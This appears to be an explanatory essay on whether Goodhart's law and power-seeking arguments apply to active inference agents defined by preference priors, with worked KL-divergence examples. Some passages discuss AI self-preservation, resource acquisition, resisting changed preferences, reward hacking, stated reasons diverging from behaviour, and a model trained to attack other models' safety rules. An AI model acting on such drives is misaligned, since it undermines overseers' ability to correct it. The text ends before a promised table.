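# Do Goodhart and power-seeking arguments apply to agents defined by predictions rather than utilities?

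## How an agent can be defined by what it predicts

Decision theory usually describes an agent by its beliefs about what each action would bring about and a utility function that assigns a number to every outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable the agent thinks each outcome is. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, has the same structure, with a reward signal in place of the utility function.

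Active inference is a theory of agents that perceive and act to minimise free energy, which is roughly the mismatch between an agent's model and what it observes. The theory came out of neuroscience, chiefly from the work of Karl Friston. Instead of giving such an agent a utility function, its designer writes its goal as a probability distribution over the states or observations the agent "expects". This distribution is called the preference prior, written P*, and the agent acts to make the world fit it. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems made up of humans and AIs, gave Filan the example of a cup of tea. Someone who predicts a cup in their hand but feels none can remove the mismatch by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup. Active inference describes both responses with the same equations.

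### Measuring the mismatch

To act on P*, the agent has to measure how far each plan would leave the world from it. The measure is the KL divergence,

KL[Q || P*] = sum over outcomes x of Q(x) × ln( Q(x) / P*(x) ),

where Q is the distribution that the agent predicts under the plan. The result comes in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical.

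Suppose a greenhouse ends the night either warm or cold, and P* assigns probability 0.8 to warm and 0.2 to cold. A plan that gives warmth a 50% chance scores 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), which is 0.22 nats. A plan that guarantees warmth scores ln(1/0.8), which is also 0.22. The agent therefore ranks these two plans equally, and ranks both below a plan that leaves the greenhouse cold one night in five. An expected-utility maximiser that valued warmth above cold would rank guaranteed warmth first.

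This P* is a soft prior, one that spreads its probability over several outcomes. A hard prior puts nearly all of it on one, and then the familiar ranking comes back:

| Chance of warmth under the plan | KL from a soft prior (0.8 warm) | KL from a hard prior (0.999 warm) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 2.76 |

The order of the two distributions inside the brackets matters. With Q first, the heavy penalties fall on outcomes that the plan makes likely and P* makes rare, and those penalties have no upper limit. If P* gave cold a probability of zero, any plan with any chance of a cold night would get an infinite score.

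### Risk, ambiguity and information gain

An active inference agent ranks its plans by expected free energy, G, and lower is better. When the preferences concern states of the world, the formula is

G(plan) = KL[ Q(s | plan) || P*(s) ] + expected entropy of P(o | s),

with s for the hidden state and o for the observation. The KL divergence is the risk. The word has nothing to do with variance or danger here; it means only the distance between the states that the agent predicts and the states in P*. The remaining term is the ambiguity, which measures how noisy the agent expects its observations to be, given the state. A perfect thermometer contributes nothing to it, one that reads correctly nine times in ten contributes 0.33 nats, and one no better than a coin contributes 0.69. That last figure is about three times the penalty for guaranteed warmth in the table's soft column, so an agent may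 well give up some fit with P* to stay where it can see. If the agent observes its state directly, the ambiguity is zero and G is risk alone.

A second version of G puts the preferences on observations and replaces the risk with KL[ Q(o | plan) || P*(o) ]. Papers often switch between the two versions, but each has a problem. The state version has a derivation, but *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, recovers from it only two of the four formulas for G in common use. The observation version yields all four if preferred observations arise from preferred states through the agent's own sensor model, but nobody had yet justified that version rigorously. The assumption also rules out many preferences over observations. A thermometer that reads correctly nine times in ten shows "warm" on at most 90% of nights, however warm the greenhouse is, so no preference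 over states corresponds to a preference for warm readings on 99% of nights.

While the agent is still learning its model, G also subtracts terms for information gain, the amount by which the agent expects its beliefs to shift once it has carried out the plan and seen the result. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) uses one such term for the agent's beliefs about how states produce observations and another for its beliefs about how actions change states. The literature calls both of these novelty. Information gain about the hidden state itself is called salience, and the observation version needs no separate term for it, because risk plus ambiguity equals minus the information gain about states, minus the expected value of ln P*(o).

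*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) uses a small maze to test what the information terms do for an agent. One of two locations is the goal, and the agent does not know which. It can settle in a safe spot for a reward of 0.33, or guess a location and get +1 if right and −1 if wrong, which averages zero on a blind guess. A cue reveals which location is the goal, but reading it takes a step and then drops the agent at a random place. Agents without an information term never sought out the cue. Agents that had the term but could only plan fixed sequences of actions could not reliably use what they learned to reach the goal. Only agents that had the term and could also plan conditionally, in the form "if I land here, then go there", solved the maze. This matters for any claim about G, because the standard formula scores fixed sequences and leaves the conditional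 part to the planner.

### From scores to actions

The agent turns these scores into a probability for each plan:

Q(plan) = softmax( −G(plan) − F(plan) ).

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results add up to one. F is the variational free energy of the observations so far, assuming the agent has been following this plan. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) shows that F is an upper bound on surprise, which is the negative log probability of those observations under the agent's model. A plan is less probable if it fits the past observations badly, which makes F high, or if it leads away from P*, which makes G high.

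Suppose the three greenhouse plans fit the past equally well. Under the soft prior, the softmax gives the 80% plan a probability of 0.38 and each of the others 0.31, which is only a slight preference. Under the hard prior, the guaranteed-warmth plan gets 0.68 and the coin-toss plan gets 0.04. But G adds up over all future steps to the planning horizon, so small differences grow. Over ten such nights, the soft-prior agent gives the 80% plan a probability of 0.82.

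A common way to get from plans to a single action is to add up, for each available action, the probabilities of all the plans that have it as their next step, and take the action with the largest total. Torresan and colleagues used this rule in a 3 × 3 grid where agents had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. Of 256 possible plans, six succeed. Some agents had a single P* for the whole journey, and others had a different P* for each step, marking out a path. Each group included agents with soft priors and agents with hard ones. All ten agents with a hard prior for every step reached the goal in each episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with a single P* did worse because of how risk is defined. Their predictions for plans they had rarely tried were vague, and a vague prediction is closer in KL to a sharp goal than a confident prediction of the wrong place is. If P* puts 0.001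 on each of the eight wrong squares, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats for a confident prediction of one of them, but 3.9 nats for a uniform prediction over the grid. Plans that fail could therefore outscore plans that work. Torresan and colleagues note that summing over plans made up for this in most of these agents, and that the effect pushes an agent to try what it has not tried, in addition to the push from the novelty terms.

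### Two distributions that look alike

That result depends on a difference that the field's vocabulary makes easy to miss. An active inference agent has two distributions over the same outcomes, a predictive model and a preference prior, P*. The predictive model should be accurate, so the agent revises it when the greenhouse turns out colder than predicted. P* should stay fixed, so if the greenhouse is colder than P* favors, the agent lights the stove to warm it.

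An agent's preferences and its predictions about observations have both been called a "prior", and sometimes both have been written as P(o). Champion and colleagues trace how some earlier papers equated the preferences with the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the predictive model gives to an observation. They insist that the two are different, and call the marginal likelihood the forecast and the preferences the target. Kulveit told Filan that the older term "fixed prior" was an unfortunate choice, and illustrated the concept with body temperature. Evolution has fixed the body's expected temperature, so a person whose temperature drops cannot revise that expectation, and the error persists until the person does something about the cold.

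So "the agent expects to be warm" can describe either a forecast or a goal. A well-built agent may forecast a cold night with full confidence while its goal distribution P* assigns a probability of 0.999 to a warm one, and this involves no error in its beliefs.

### Other designs in the same family

In **control as inference**, a planner chooses actions by conditioning on success. It assumes that it will reach the preferred state and then infers the most probable course of action to get there, which *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) presents as a reversal of the usual search for an action that leads to a goal. Preferences weight whole trajectories, commonly by the exponential of their reward. Active inference belongs to this family and adds the terms for ambiguity and information gain. Without them only the risk term remains, which *Sophisticated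 Inference* (2020) identifies with KL control, an older engineering method. Planners in this family are known to treat chance outcomes as if they controlled them. For example, a planner that conditions on being rich may infer that it bought a winning lottery ticket. Nuijten and de Vries include in their comparison an objective with a correction that prevents this kind of error.

**Agents that only minimise surprise** have no P*. They keep a model of their observations and choose actions that lead to observations that are probable under it. The surprise is 0.22 nats for an observation with probability 0.8 and 4.6 nats for one with probability 0.01. The agent revises its model to fit the world and also acts to make the world fit the same model. Kulveit told Filan that a system without fixed priors would by default try to make its environment more predictable, after exploring a little to learn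 where its inputs come from. Some texts on active inference describe every agent as a minimiser of surprise, but their models already include preferences, so the agents they describe are P* agents.

**Planners that steer a learned world model towards a goal image** come from robotics and draw little on Friston's work. For *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the missing parts of a scene in a compressed internal representation rather than in pixels. They then used under 62 hours of unlabelled robot video to teach a second network how actions change that representation. The operator sets a task by showing the robot a picture of the desired result. The planner tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture's representation. The robot executes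 the first action, observes the result and replans. Neither training nor planning uses a reward. In three reaching tasks the arm came within 4 cm of its target, but moving an object from one place to another required two intermediate pictures in addition to the final one.

Successors published in 2026 keep the same rule but change the details. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) applies it with a model of only 15 million parameters and measures the squared distance at the end of the plan. The planner in *UniJEPA* (2026) sums the distance over every step, so it penalises a slow approach as well as a wrong final state. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20% improvement in grasping success over the 2025 system, and *LeWAM* (2026) trains one model that can either act directly or plan. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (January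 2026) described results from this line of work as "promising yet still limited".

A goal image is close to a very hard preference prior. Squared distance to the goal is, up to scale and a constant, the negative logarithm of a bell curve centred on the goal, so minimising the distance means seeking the point where that curve is highest. But these planners predict one future rather than a spread of futures, so they have no distribution to match, and ambiguity and information gain do not affect their choice.

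### Two arguments about agents that optimise

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it strongly. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, all of which can affect a grower who judges plants' health by a thermometer. In the regressional variant, choosing the bed with the highest reading out of a hundred also selects for thermometer error. In the extremal variant, warmer is better over the usual range, but the plants die at 60°C. In the causal variant, holding a match to the thermometer raises the reading without helping the plants. In the adversarial variant, a worker whose pay depends on the reading may hang the thermometer next to the stove.

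Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few means serve a wide range of final goals. Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that capable goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent this. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its usual form, which is that an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to stay in existence and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. The worry is that such agents would seek power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Later theorems have made parts of this argument precise for agents with reward functions.

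The Goodhart and power-seeking arguments originally concerned agents that maximize a number. An agent with a preference prior instead minimizes a divergence, and can in principle stop when it reaches zero. If the prior is soft, the agent may even rank certain success below a mixture of outcomes. This seems like a real difference, but it could be only notational if ln P*, the log of the preference prior, is just a utility function in another form. Do Goodhart's law and the pull towards power still apply to agents defined by predictions? And do these agents pose an additional danger, since an agent that does better when its predictions come true has a possible reason to make the world easier to predict?

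## The view that matching a preferred distribution is safer than maximising a reward

Several researchers who work on active inference expect it to produce safer machines than reward learning. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) calls it "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". The case for this view rests on four independent arguments. First, an agent can match a distribution exactly, whereas a reward can always be larger. Second, living things keep their needs within bounds rather than maximising them. Third, the agent's objective includes uncertainty, which gives it a reason to gather information before acting. Fourth, the agent represents its beliefs and preferences separately, so people can inspect and correct both.

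### A goal with a best possible score

The argument from a finite goal concerns the risk term in G, which cannot fall below zero. Once the greenhouse agent has a plan that matches its soft prior, the risk is zero, and more stoves or fuel cannot reduce it. An agent that earns a point for every degree of warmth, by contrast, can always score higher by adding heat.

Part of this contrast comes from the choice of reward. A reward of 1 for a warm night and 0 for a cold one is also bounded, but its expected value still rises as the probability of a warm night goes from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%, so the maximiser always gains from a spare stove. The hard prior of 0.999 keeps most of this incentive, since going from 99% to 99.9% lowers the divergence by 0.014 nats. The argument is therefore strongest for soft priors. It is also weaker for versions of G that subtract information gain, because an agent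 that has matched P* can still improve its score while it has more to learn.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proposes a similar approach that doesn't use a preferred distribution. Its agents try to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target instead of maximising it.

### The same idea in language-model training

Developers of language models already use a form of distribution matching. A common way to train a chatbot is to fit a reward model to people's judgements of which of two texts is better, and then to adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores it highly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if reward is the only objective, the best possible chatbot puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even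 if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers usually counter it with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

J = expected reward − β × KL[ π || π₀ ],

where π is the chatbot in training, π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that maximising J is the same as minimising KL[ π || π* ], where the target π* gives each text x a probability proportional to

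π₀(x) × exp( r(x)/β ).

This is a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward r as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole sequences of states.

Suppose two replies start out equally likely, and the reward is 1 for one and 0 for the other. With β = 1, the target gives the better reply a probability of 0.73. With β = 0.1, it gives that reply a probability of 0.99995, so matching the target is almost the same as maximising the reward. β therefore plays the same role for a chatbot as the choice between a soft and a hard prior plays for an active inference agent.

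Korbak and colleagues name active inference as a framework that avoids collapse for the same reason. They do not claim that matching a distribution fixes a bad reward. A reward model is always a proxy, and if it scores a text too highly, the target distribution built from it gives that text too much probability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that the penalty increased proxy reward but not true reward, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the penalty can fail completely when very large errors in the reward are not rare enough. The parallel with active inference is also imperfect, because a chatbot's target covers its own outputs, which it controls, while an active inference agent's P* covers the world, which the agent may be unable to bring into an exact match.

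*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) turns the reward into a target distribution and trains the model to match it, in order to preserve several good lines of reasoning. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, two standard reward-maximising methods, though PPO scored higher on two of the six. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 35.6%, PPO 32.0% and GRPO 32.5%. FlowRL also did better on three coding benchmarks, and a language model acting as judge rated its solutions nearly twice as diverse as PPO's.

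None of these experiments measured reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. They support distribution matching as a way to keep answers varied and accurate, but they don't show whether it is safer. Zhu and colleagues also prove that their objective amounts to maximising reward and entropy together while staying close to the original model, so matching and maximising are less opposed than they sound.

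Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that FlowRL's training broke down under a noisy reward, and developed a more stable version. The method will match a harmful target as readily as a good one. Among other things, they used it to train a model that attacks other models' safety rules, and its attacks had an average success rate of 82.5% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

### Bounded needs in living things

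Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that AI goals should resemble biological needs. An animal suffers from too much food or warmth as well as from too little, and it cannot make up for a lack of one thing with a surplus of another. Pihlakas proposes giving each need a target and penalising the squared distance from it:

score = − sum over needs of weight × (amount − target)².

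Suppose an agent needs 10 units of food and 10 of water, with weights of 1. If its score were the total it collected, 20 units of food and no water would score the same as 10 of each. Under the squared formula, the unbalanced result scores −200 and the balanced one scores 0. The agent can stop once every need is on target, so if asked for 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and stops. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept correction, because its design assumes that targets may change, and an agent that has met its targets has no strong reason to prevent new ones.

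*Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards* (2022), a post by the researcher Beren Millidge, connects this to Goodhart's law. Eating is a good proxy for health until food is plentiful, when an animal with a fixed reward for eating would eat itself to death. Hunger that fades as the animal eats prevents this. Millidge adds that one could rewrite the changing hunger as a fixed reward over the animal's whole history without losing the protection, which comes from the negative feedback.

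That concession matters for agents defined by predictions because Pihlakas's formula is an ordinary utility function with a peak. Like the squared distance to a goal image, it also corresponds to a bell-shaped P*. The homeostasis argument therefore supports goals with a peak, whether the designer writes them as a utility function or as a preferred distribution.

Both writers also name weaknesses. Someone has to tune the feedback loop in advance, and Millidge gives obesity as a case where rich food arrived after evolution had tuned it. Pihlakas warns that adding up discrepancies the wrong way can bring back Goodhart's law. With squared penalties, for example, a shortfall of 10 carries a penalty of 100 if it falls on one person, but a total penalty of only 10 if it is spread evenly over ten people. A target that the agent can never reach may absorb all its effort, because it always remains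 the need furthest from satisfaction. Some instrumental goals, such as money or guarantees against future risks, have no natural limit. In *Research agenda for training aligned AIs*, Pihlakas gives most of these diminishing returns instead of a target range, which weakens the agent's incentive to pursue them but never removes it.

Pihlakas reports that he has used homeostatic objectives in workforce-planning software for 15 years. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduces a set of small simulated worlds for testing how AI agents handle bounded needs.

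### Looking before acting

An agent that minimises the full G has a reason to gather information. Suppose one greenhouse valve lets in steam, another lets in cold air, and a sign shows which is which. If the agent considers both arrangements equally likely, reading the sign is worth ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, in the information term. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, argues that this kind of curiosity makes learning more directed, and that the drive to minimise surprise naturally makes the agent averse to risk. Wen contrasts this with reward learners, which may explore unsafely in pursuit of a badly specified reward.

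A reward maximiser that plans ahead would also read the sign, because the answer helps it get warmth. But G assigns value to the answer even when the agent has no use for it. This can prevent careless mistakes, but it also gives the agent a reason to experiment. Opening a valve reveals as much as reading the sign, so the information term scores both equally, and only the risk term can penalise chilling the plants.

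The uncertainty in G is also limited to the state of the world and the agent's model of it. P* is taken as given, so the agent may check carefully whether the greenhouse is warm without ever considering whether the grower wanted it warm.

### Beliefs and preferences that people can read

*Active Inference: A method for Phenotyping Agency in AI systems?* (2026) argues that separating an agent's beliefs from its preferences makes strange behaviour easier to diagnose. The decision rule is always the same, so the fault must lie in the agent's beliefs, its preferences or the assumptions of its model. If the greenhouse agent lets the plants freeze, an engineer can check whether it believed the night was warm or whether its P* favoured cold.

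*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) likewise recommends active inference because it includes an explicit account of an agent's beliefs. Its authors all list an affiliation with VERSES, an AI company. The paper also defines intelligence as a system's capacity to generate evidence for its own existence, which fits poorly with the hope that such systems will not resist being switched off.

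*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* claims that any reinforcement learner that meets certain assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some implicit beliefs and preferences. If that is right, the two kinds of agent need not behave differently, and the advantage of active inference lies in stating the preferences explicitly so that people can find them.

This advantage shrinks when the agent learns its own preferences. Safron, Sheikhbahaee and colleagues (2022), in *Dream of Being*, propose to solve alignment problems by combining active inference with socioemotional value learning. The related *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment* (2022) models how an agent might form a personality as it repeatedly selects plans and learns preferences. If an agent learned its preferences this way, designers would not have to write human values as a probability distribution,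 but people would have to interpret the P* it had learned.

### A proposal to write the model in ordinary language

Preferences can be hard to read even when designers write them by hand. Wen, who works at IBM, concedes that existing agents usually store preferences as numbers, which in complex settings are no more transparent than the weights of a neural network. He proposes writing the agent's whole model in ordinary language and having a large language model reason with it.

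Each agent in Wen's design has four sets of statements, which describe how states produce observations, how actions change states, what the agent prefers and what it believes at the start. When an observation arrives, the language model assesses the free energy in words, using two equivalent formulas, and repeats this until the two assessments agree. It ranks plans by G in the same way. The agent then carries out the best plan itself, delegates it or recruits specialists. The agents form a hierarchy with human values at the top, and each agent receives preferences from the level above and sends reports of errors back up.

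Wen claims this design has several safety properties. People can inspect the agents' beliefs and preferences, and the agents respond to correction. A failure in one agent cannot spread upwards without approval from a higher level, and several agents can check a critical decision. The agents should also learn to limit their effort, for example by setting a puzzle aside after 15 minutes and a million tokens.

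Wen tested none of these properties. He describes the work as conceptual and proposes future experiments on ARC, a collection of visual puzzles, to measure how well agents respond to correction and whether they keep their original constraints. He also expects instrumental convergence, with agents managing resources, preserving themselves and building reputations they can use in bargaining. As a safeguard, he requires them to state such subgoals in words, as extensions of the preferences they were given.

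This safeguard works only if the stated reasons drive the agent's behaviour. Wen warns that models trained on written principles may learn to give safe-sounding answers unconnected to what they do, and his own agents could learn to do the same. Also, a language model that rates a plan as having low free energy is not calculating G, so proofs about G do not apply to its rating.

### What would have to be true

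A finite goal, such as matching P*, restrains an agent only if the agent can reach it and can tell that it has, and if no other term in the objective keeps rewarding further action. Maintaining the match must also take few resources, because an agent that has to keep a greenhouse at its target for years has a reason to hold reserves of fuel.

Homeostasis would work in machines if designers could identify the variables that matter, set a healthy range for each and measure them reliably. The ranges would also have to stay right when conditions change. In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Millidge expects an agent to have less incentive to seek power when the acceptable range is broad and fairly easy to reach.

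Uncertainty makes an agent careful about what people want only if the agent is uncertain about P* itself, and so treats its stated preferences as evidence rather than as final. The agent also needs harmless ways to learn, or a risk term strong enough to rule out the harmful ones.

Readable preferences help if they are the ones the agent acts on, if people can still understand them in a system of realistic size, and if the agent lets people change them. Keeping P* separate does not guarantee that the agent will allow changes. The agent may resist a new P* because it predicts that the change would lead to outcomes its present P* makes improbable.

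## The view that a preference prior is a utility function in other notation

If P* is only a utility function written as probabilities, much of the safety case for active inference fails, and arguments about reward maximisers apply unchanged. Some researchers who build these agents hold something close to this view. Torresan and colleagues think that active inference and reinforcement learning differ less than many papers suggest. They point out that somebody has to choose P*, and that this choice serves the same purpose as designing a reward. A hard prior corresponds to a sparse reward, given only at the goal. A soft prior corresponds to a dense reward, which also gives some credit for getting close. A series of priors that marks out a path corresponds to reward shaping in reinforcement learning. In larger systems, researchers often feed the agent the reward signal from a standard test environment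 as an observation, and have P* favour high values of it.

### Translating in both directions

To get a utility function from a preference prior, take the logarithm:

u(x) = ln P*(x).

Under the soft greenhouse prior, a warm night is worth ln 0.8, or −0.22, and a cold night is worth ln 0.2, or −1.61. To go back, raise e to the power of each utility and divide by the total, so that the results add up to one:

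P*(x) = exp( u(x)/T ) / sum over outcomes y of exp( u(y)/T ).

T is called the temperature. A low temperature gives nearly all the probability to the best outcome (a hard prior), and a high one makes the probabilities more even. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) use the same formula with β in place of 1/T, and treat β as a measure of how motivated the agent is to reach rewarding states. They write that "log priors can be interpreted as reward functions and vice-versa". Friston is a co-author, so at least some of the theory's proponents share this reading.

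The temperature matters because P* depends on the scale of the utilities, while an expected-utility maximiser's ranking of plans does not. At T = 1, utilities of 1 for warm and 0 for cold give warmth a probability of 0.73, and doubling the utilities raises it to 0.88. A single set of preferences in the decision theorist's sense therefore corresponds to a family of preference priors, from nearly uniform to highly concentrated.

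Over many steps, adding rewards corresponds to multiplying probabilities. If each warm night earns the same reward, the nights are independent under the matching P*. A P* over whole histories can also express goals that no nightly reward can, such as exactly one warm night out of two. The matching utility function then has to score both nights together.

Some utility functions have no P*. Probabilities sum to one, so over an infinite list of outcomes they must shrink towards zero, and their logarithms must fall without limit. Suppose an agent gets one point per paperclip, with no limit on the number of paperclips. Normalizing P* at T = 1 would mean dividing by exp(0) + exp(1) + exp(2) and so on, which is infinite, and the sum is infinite at any other temperature too. If paperclips are capped at a million, P* exists and puts most of its probability on the full million.

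*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), a post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, interprets the translation in terms of codes. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome that has probability p under its model, so probable outcomes get short codewords. In a code built from the soft greenhouse prior, reporting a warm night takes 0.32 bits and reporting a cold one takes 2.32. The plan with the highest expected ln P* is therefore the plan with the shortest expected report. On this account, any expected-utility maximiser is trying to make the world easy to describe with one particular model, which sounds a lot like active inference.

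### When the two kinds of agent provably act alike

Da Costa and colleagues proved several results about when active inference maximises reward. All of them assume that the agent knows the reward R and how its actions change the world, that P* is proportional to exp(βR), and that β goes to infinity. In that limit, P* puts all its probability on the states with the highest reward.

In a fully observed world, where G consists only of risk, every plan that minimises G in this limit also maximises expected reward. If several plans tie on reward, the agent takes the one whose future states have the highest entropy, which makes its outcome the hardest to predict. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open. That overstates it, since an agent that cannot predict which room it will end up in may also be unable to choose the room.

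A stricter criterion is Bellman optimality, which requires the agent to choose the best action in every situation that could arise. The standard active inference scheme meets this criterion only when it plans a single step ahead, because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose the old greenhouse stove works on 70% of nights. The agent could instead order a new heater, which is equally likely to arrive as a gas or an electric model, and connect it to the matching supply. This always works if the agent looks at the heater before connecting it. But the fixed sequence "order, then connect the gas" works only half the time, as does "order, then connect the electricity", so the standard scheme keeps the old stove.

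Sophisticated inference, a later scheme, scores each action assuming that the agent will choose well in whatever situation follows. It would order the heater. Da Costa and colleagues show that in the same limit it coincides with backward induction, a classical method that solves a decision problem by working backward from the last step. Sophisticated inference is therefore Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps.

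The result about maximising expected reward also holds in partially observed worlds, provided the agent infers the hidden state exactly. Published versions of sophisticated inference generally approximate that inference, so how well they maximise reward depends on how good the approximation is.

These theorems describe the limit as priors get harder, and they don't cover soft priors. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, a β of 4.6 gives success a probability of 0.99 and a β of 6.9 gives it 0.999. No finite β reaches the limit, though a hard enough prior will usually produce the same choice from a given list of plans as the limit would.

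There is also some experimental evidence. Da Costa and colleagues cite a comparison in which an active inference agent and a Bayesian reinforcement learner behaved similarly when the preferences concerned outcomes. When the experimenters removed the reward signal, both agents chose plans that gained information.

Control as inference also links reward to log probability. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) explain in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that its planners add a yes-or-no variable to the model, which stands for having acted optimally, and condition on "yes", rather than building their goals into a distribution over outcomes. The usual choice makes the log probability of "yes" equal to the reward, up to a constant. A companion paper from 2020, *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference*, identifies how value is encoded as the main difference between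 the two frameworks. Control as inference, also called maximum entropy reinforcement learning, maximises entropy as well as reward, and the translation between reward and log probability leaves out the entropy.

### What the translation leaves over

An active inference agent in a fully observed world does not maximise expected ln P*. It minimises a KL divergence, which splits into two parts:

KL[ Q || P* ] = − expected ln P* − entropy of Q.

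The expected ln P* is the expected utility from the translation. The entropy measures how spread out the agent's predictions are, and because it enters with a minus sign, more spread lowers the divergence. In Wentworth's terms, the utility maximiser makes the report as short as possible, while the KL minimiser minimises only the extra length that comes from using a code built for P* instead of one built for Q.

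Suppose P* assigns success a probability of 0.9 and the agent observes the result directly. The table compares four plans, with all figures in nats.

| Chance of success under the plan | Minus expected ln P* | Entropy of Q | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.127 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| 100% | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |

If only the 80% and 99% plans are available, the active inference agent prefers the 80% plan, because 0.044 is lower than 0.071. A maximiser of expected ln P* prefers the 99% plan, because its expected ln P* is −0.127, compared with −0.545 for the 80% plan. Both agents have the same P* and the same beliefs about what each plan would do.

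No other choice of utilities for success and failure removes the disagreement. Expected utility is linear in the chance of success, so its best value always lies at one end of the range, whereas the KL divergence is lowest at 90%. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the 80% plan and the 99% plan, its overall chance of success is 89.5%, and the divergence falls to about 0.0001. It therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to both plans, which an expected-utility maximiser would never do.

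Aiming for a 0.9 probability of warmth each night also differs from aiming for nine warm nights out of ten. Suppose the agent has complete control over the greenhouse for ten nights. If it plans nine warm nights and one deliberately cold one, its total divergence is 3.25 nats. If it guarantees ten warm nights, the total is 1.05. The total is zero only if it leaves each night to chance, with a 90% probability of warmth. The target concerns how sure the agent is beforehand, so nobody can tell from a record of warm and cold nights whether the agent met it.

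How much this matters depends on how soft the prior is. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent takes the more reliable plan when β times the gain in the chance of success exceeds the loss of entropy. Going from 80% to 99% gains 0.19 and loses 0.444 nats, so the agent switches once β passes 2.34, or a target of about 0.912. A designer who wrote 0.92 instead of 0.9 would get an agent that prefers the 99% plan. At 0.9 the agent prefers the 80% plan only weakly. It would choose that plan every time if it always took the best score, but only 50.7% of the time if it drew its plan at random from the softmax.

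This complicates Torresan and colleagues' comparison of soft priors with dense rewards. In their grid, a soft prior gives squares near the goal more probability than squares far away, which guides the agent as a dense reward would. But a reward learner that gets partial credit for nearby squares still does best on the goal, whereas a KL minimiser with a soft prior would ideally be on each square with the probability P* gives it. The probabilities in P* both measure how good each outcome is and set a target for how often to expect it, and a designer may have only one of these in mind.

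The entropy of Q also does not distinguish chance in the world from the agent's ignorance. This accounts for most of the odd result in the same experiment, where plans the agents had rarely tried could outscore plans that worked. If the preference prior puts 0.001 on each of the eight wrong squares, a uniform prediction over the grid scores 3.0 nats better than a confident prediction of one wrong square. About 0.8 of this comes from the one-in-nine chance of landing on the goal, which a utility maximiser would also count. The other 2.2 are the entropy of the uniform prediction, a bonus the agent gets for not knowing where the plan leads. Torresan and colleagues suggest softer priors to limit the problem in worlds where actions have predictable effects.

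### How the answer depends on the version of G

The agent's preference for the 80% plan relies on the chance being in the world and on a sensor that reports the result perfectly. When the preferences concern observations, one can write G as

G = − expected ln P*(o) − information gain,

where the information gain equals the entropy of the observations minus the ambiguity. An agent that minimises this version therefore gets credit for spread only when the spread tells it something about the world.

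Suppose the agent already knows that the greenhouse is warm and must decide which of two gauges to read. In a warm greenhouse, the old gauge shows "warm" 80% of the time and the new one 99% of the time. P* gives a "warm" reading a probability of 0.9. The readings vary just as much as the outcomes did before, but the agent learns nothing about the greenhouse from them, so the information gain is zero. G is then 0.545 for the old gauge and 0.127 for the new one, the same as the utility maximiser's costs, so the agent reads the new gauge.

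Millidge and colleagues question whether G is the right objective. Active inference texts often present G as the natural extension of the variational free energy, F, to the future. Millidge and colleagues extend F more directly and get an objective that discourages exploration. Subtracting the information gain from this objective gives G, so the drive to explore is, as they put it, "present by construction" and does not follow from minimising free energy.

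They propose an alternative, the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence between the agent's joint predictions of states and observations and a version of those predictions that it would prefer. Like G, it rewards information gain, but it also rewards noisy observations. If the agent's beliefs after each observation are exact, it equals KL[ Q(o) || P*(o) ], the risk over observations without the ambiguity term, so an agent with this objective would read the old gauge.

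The table gives the scores for the 80% and 99% options when P* assigns the preferred observation a probability of 0.9. In each pair, the agent chooses the option with the lower score.

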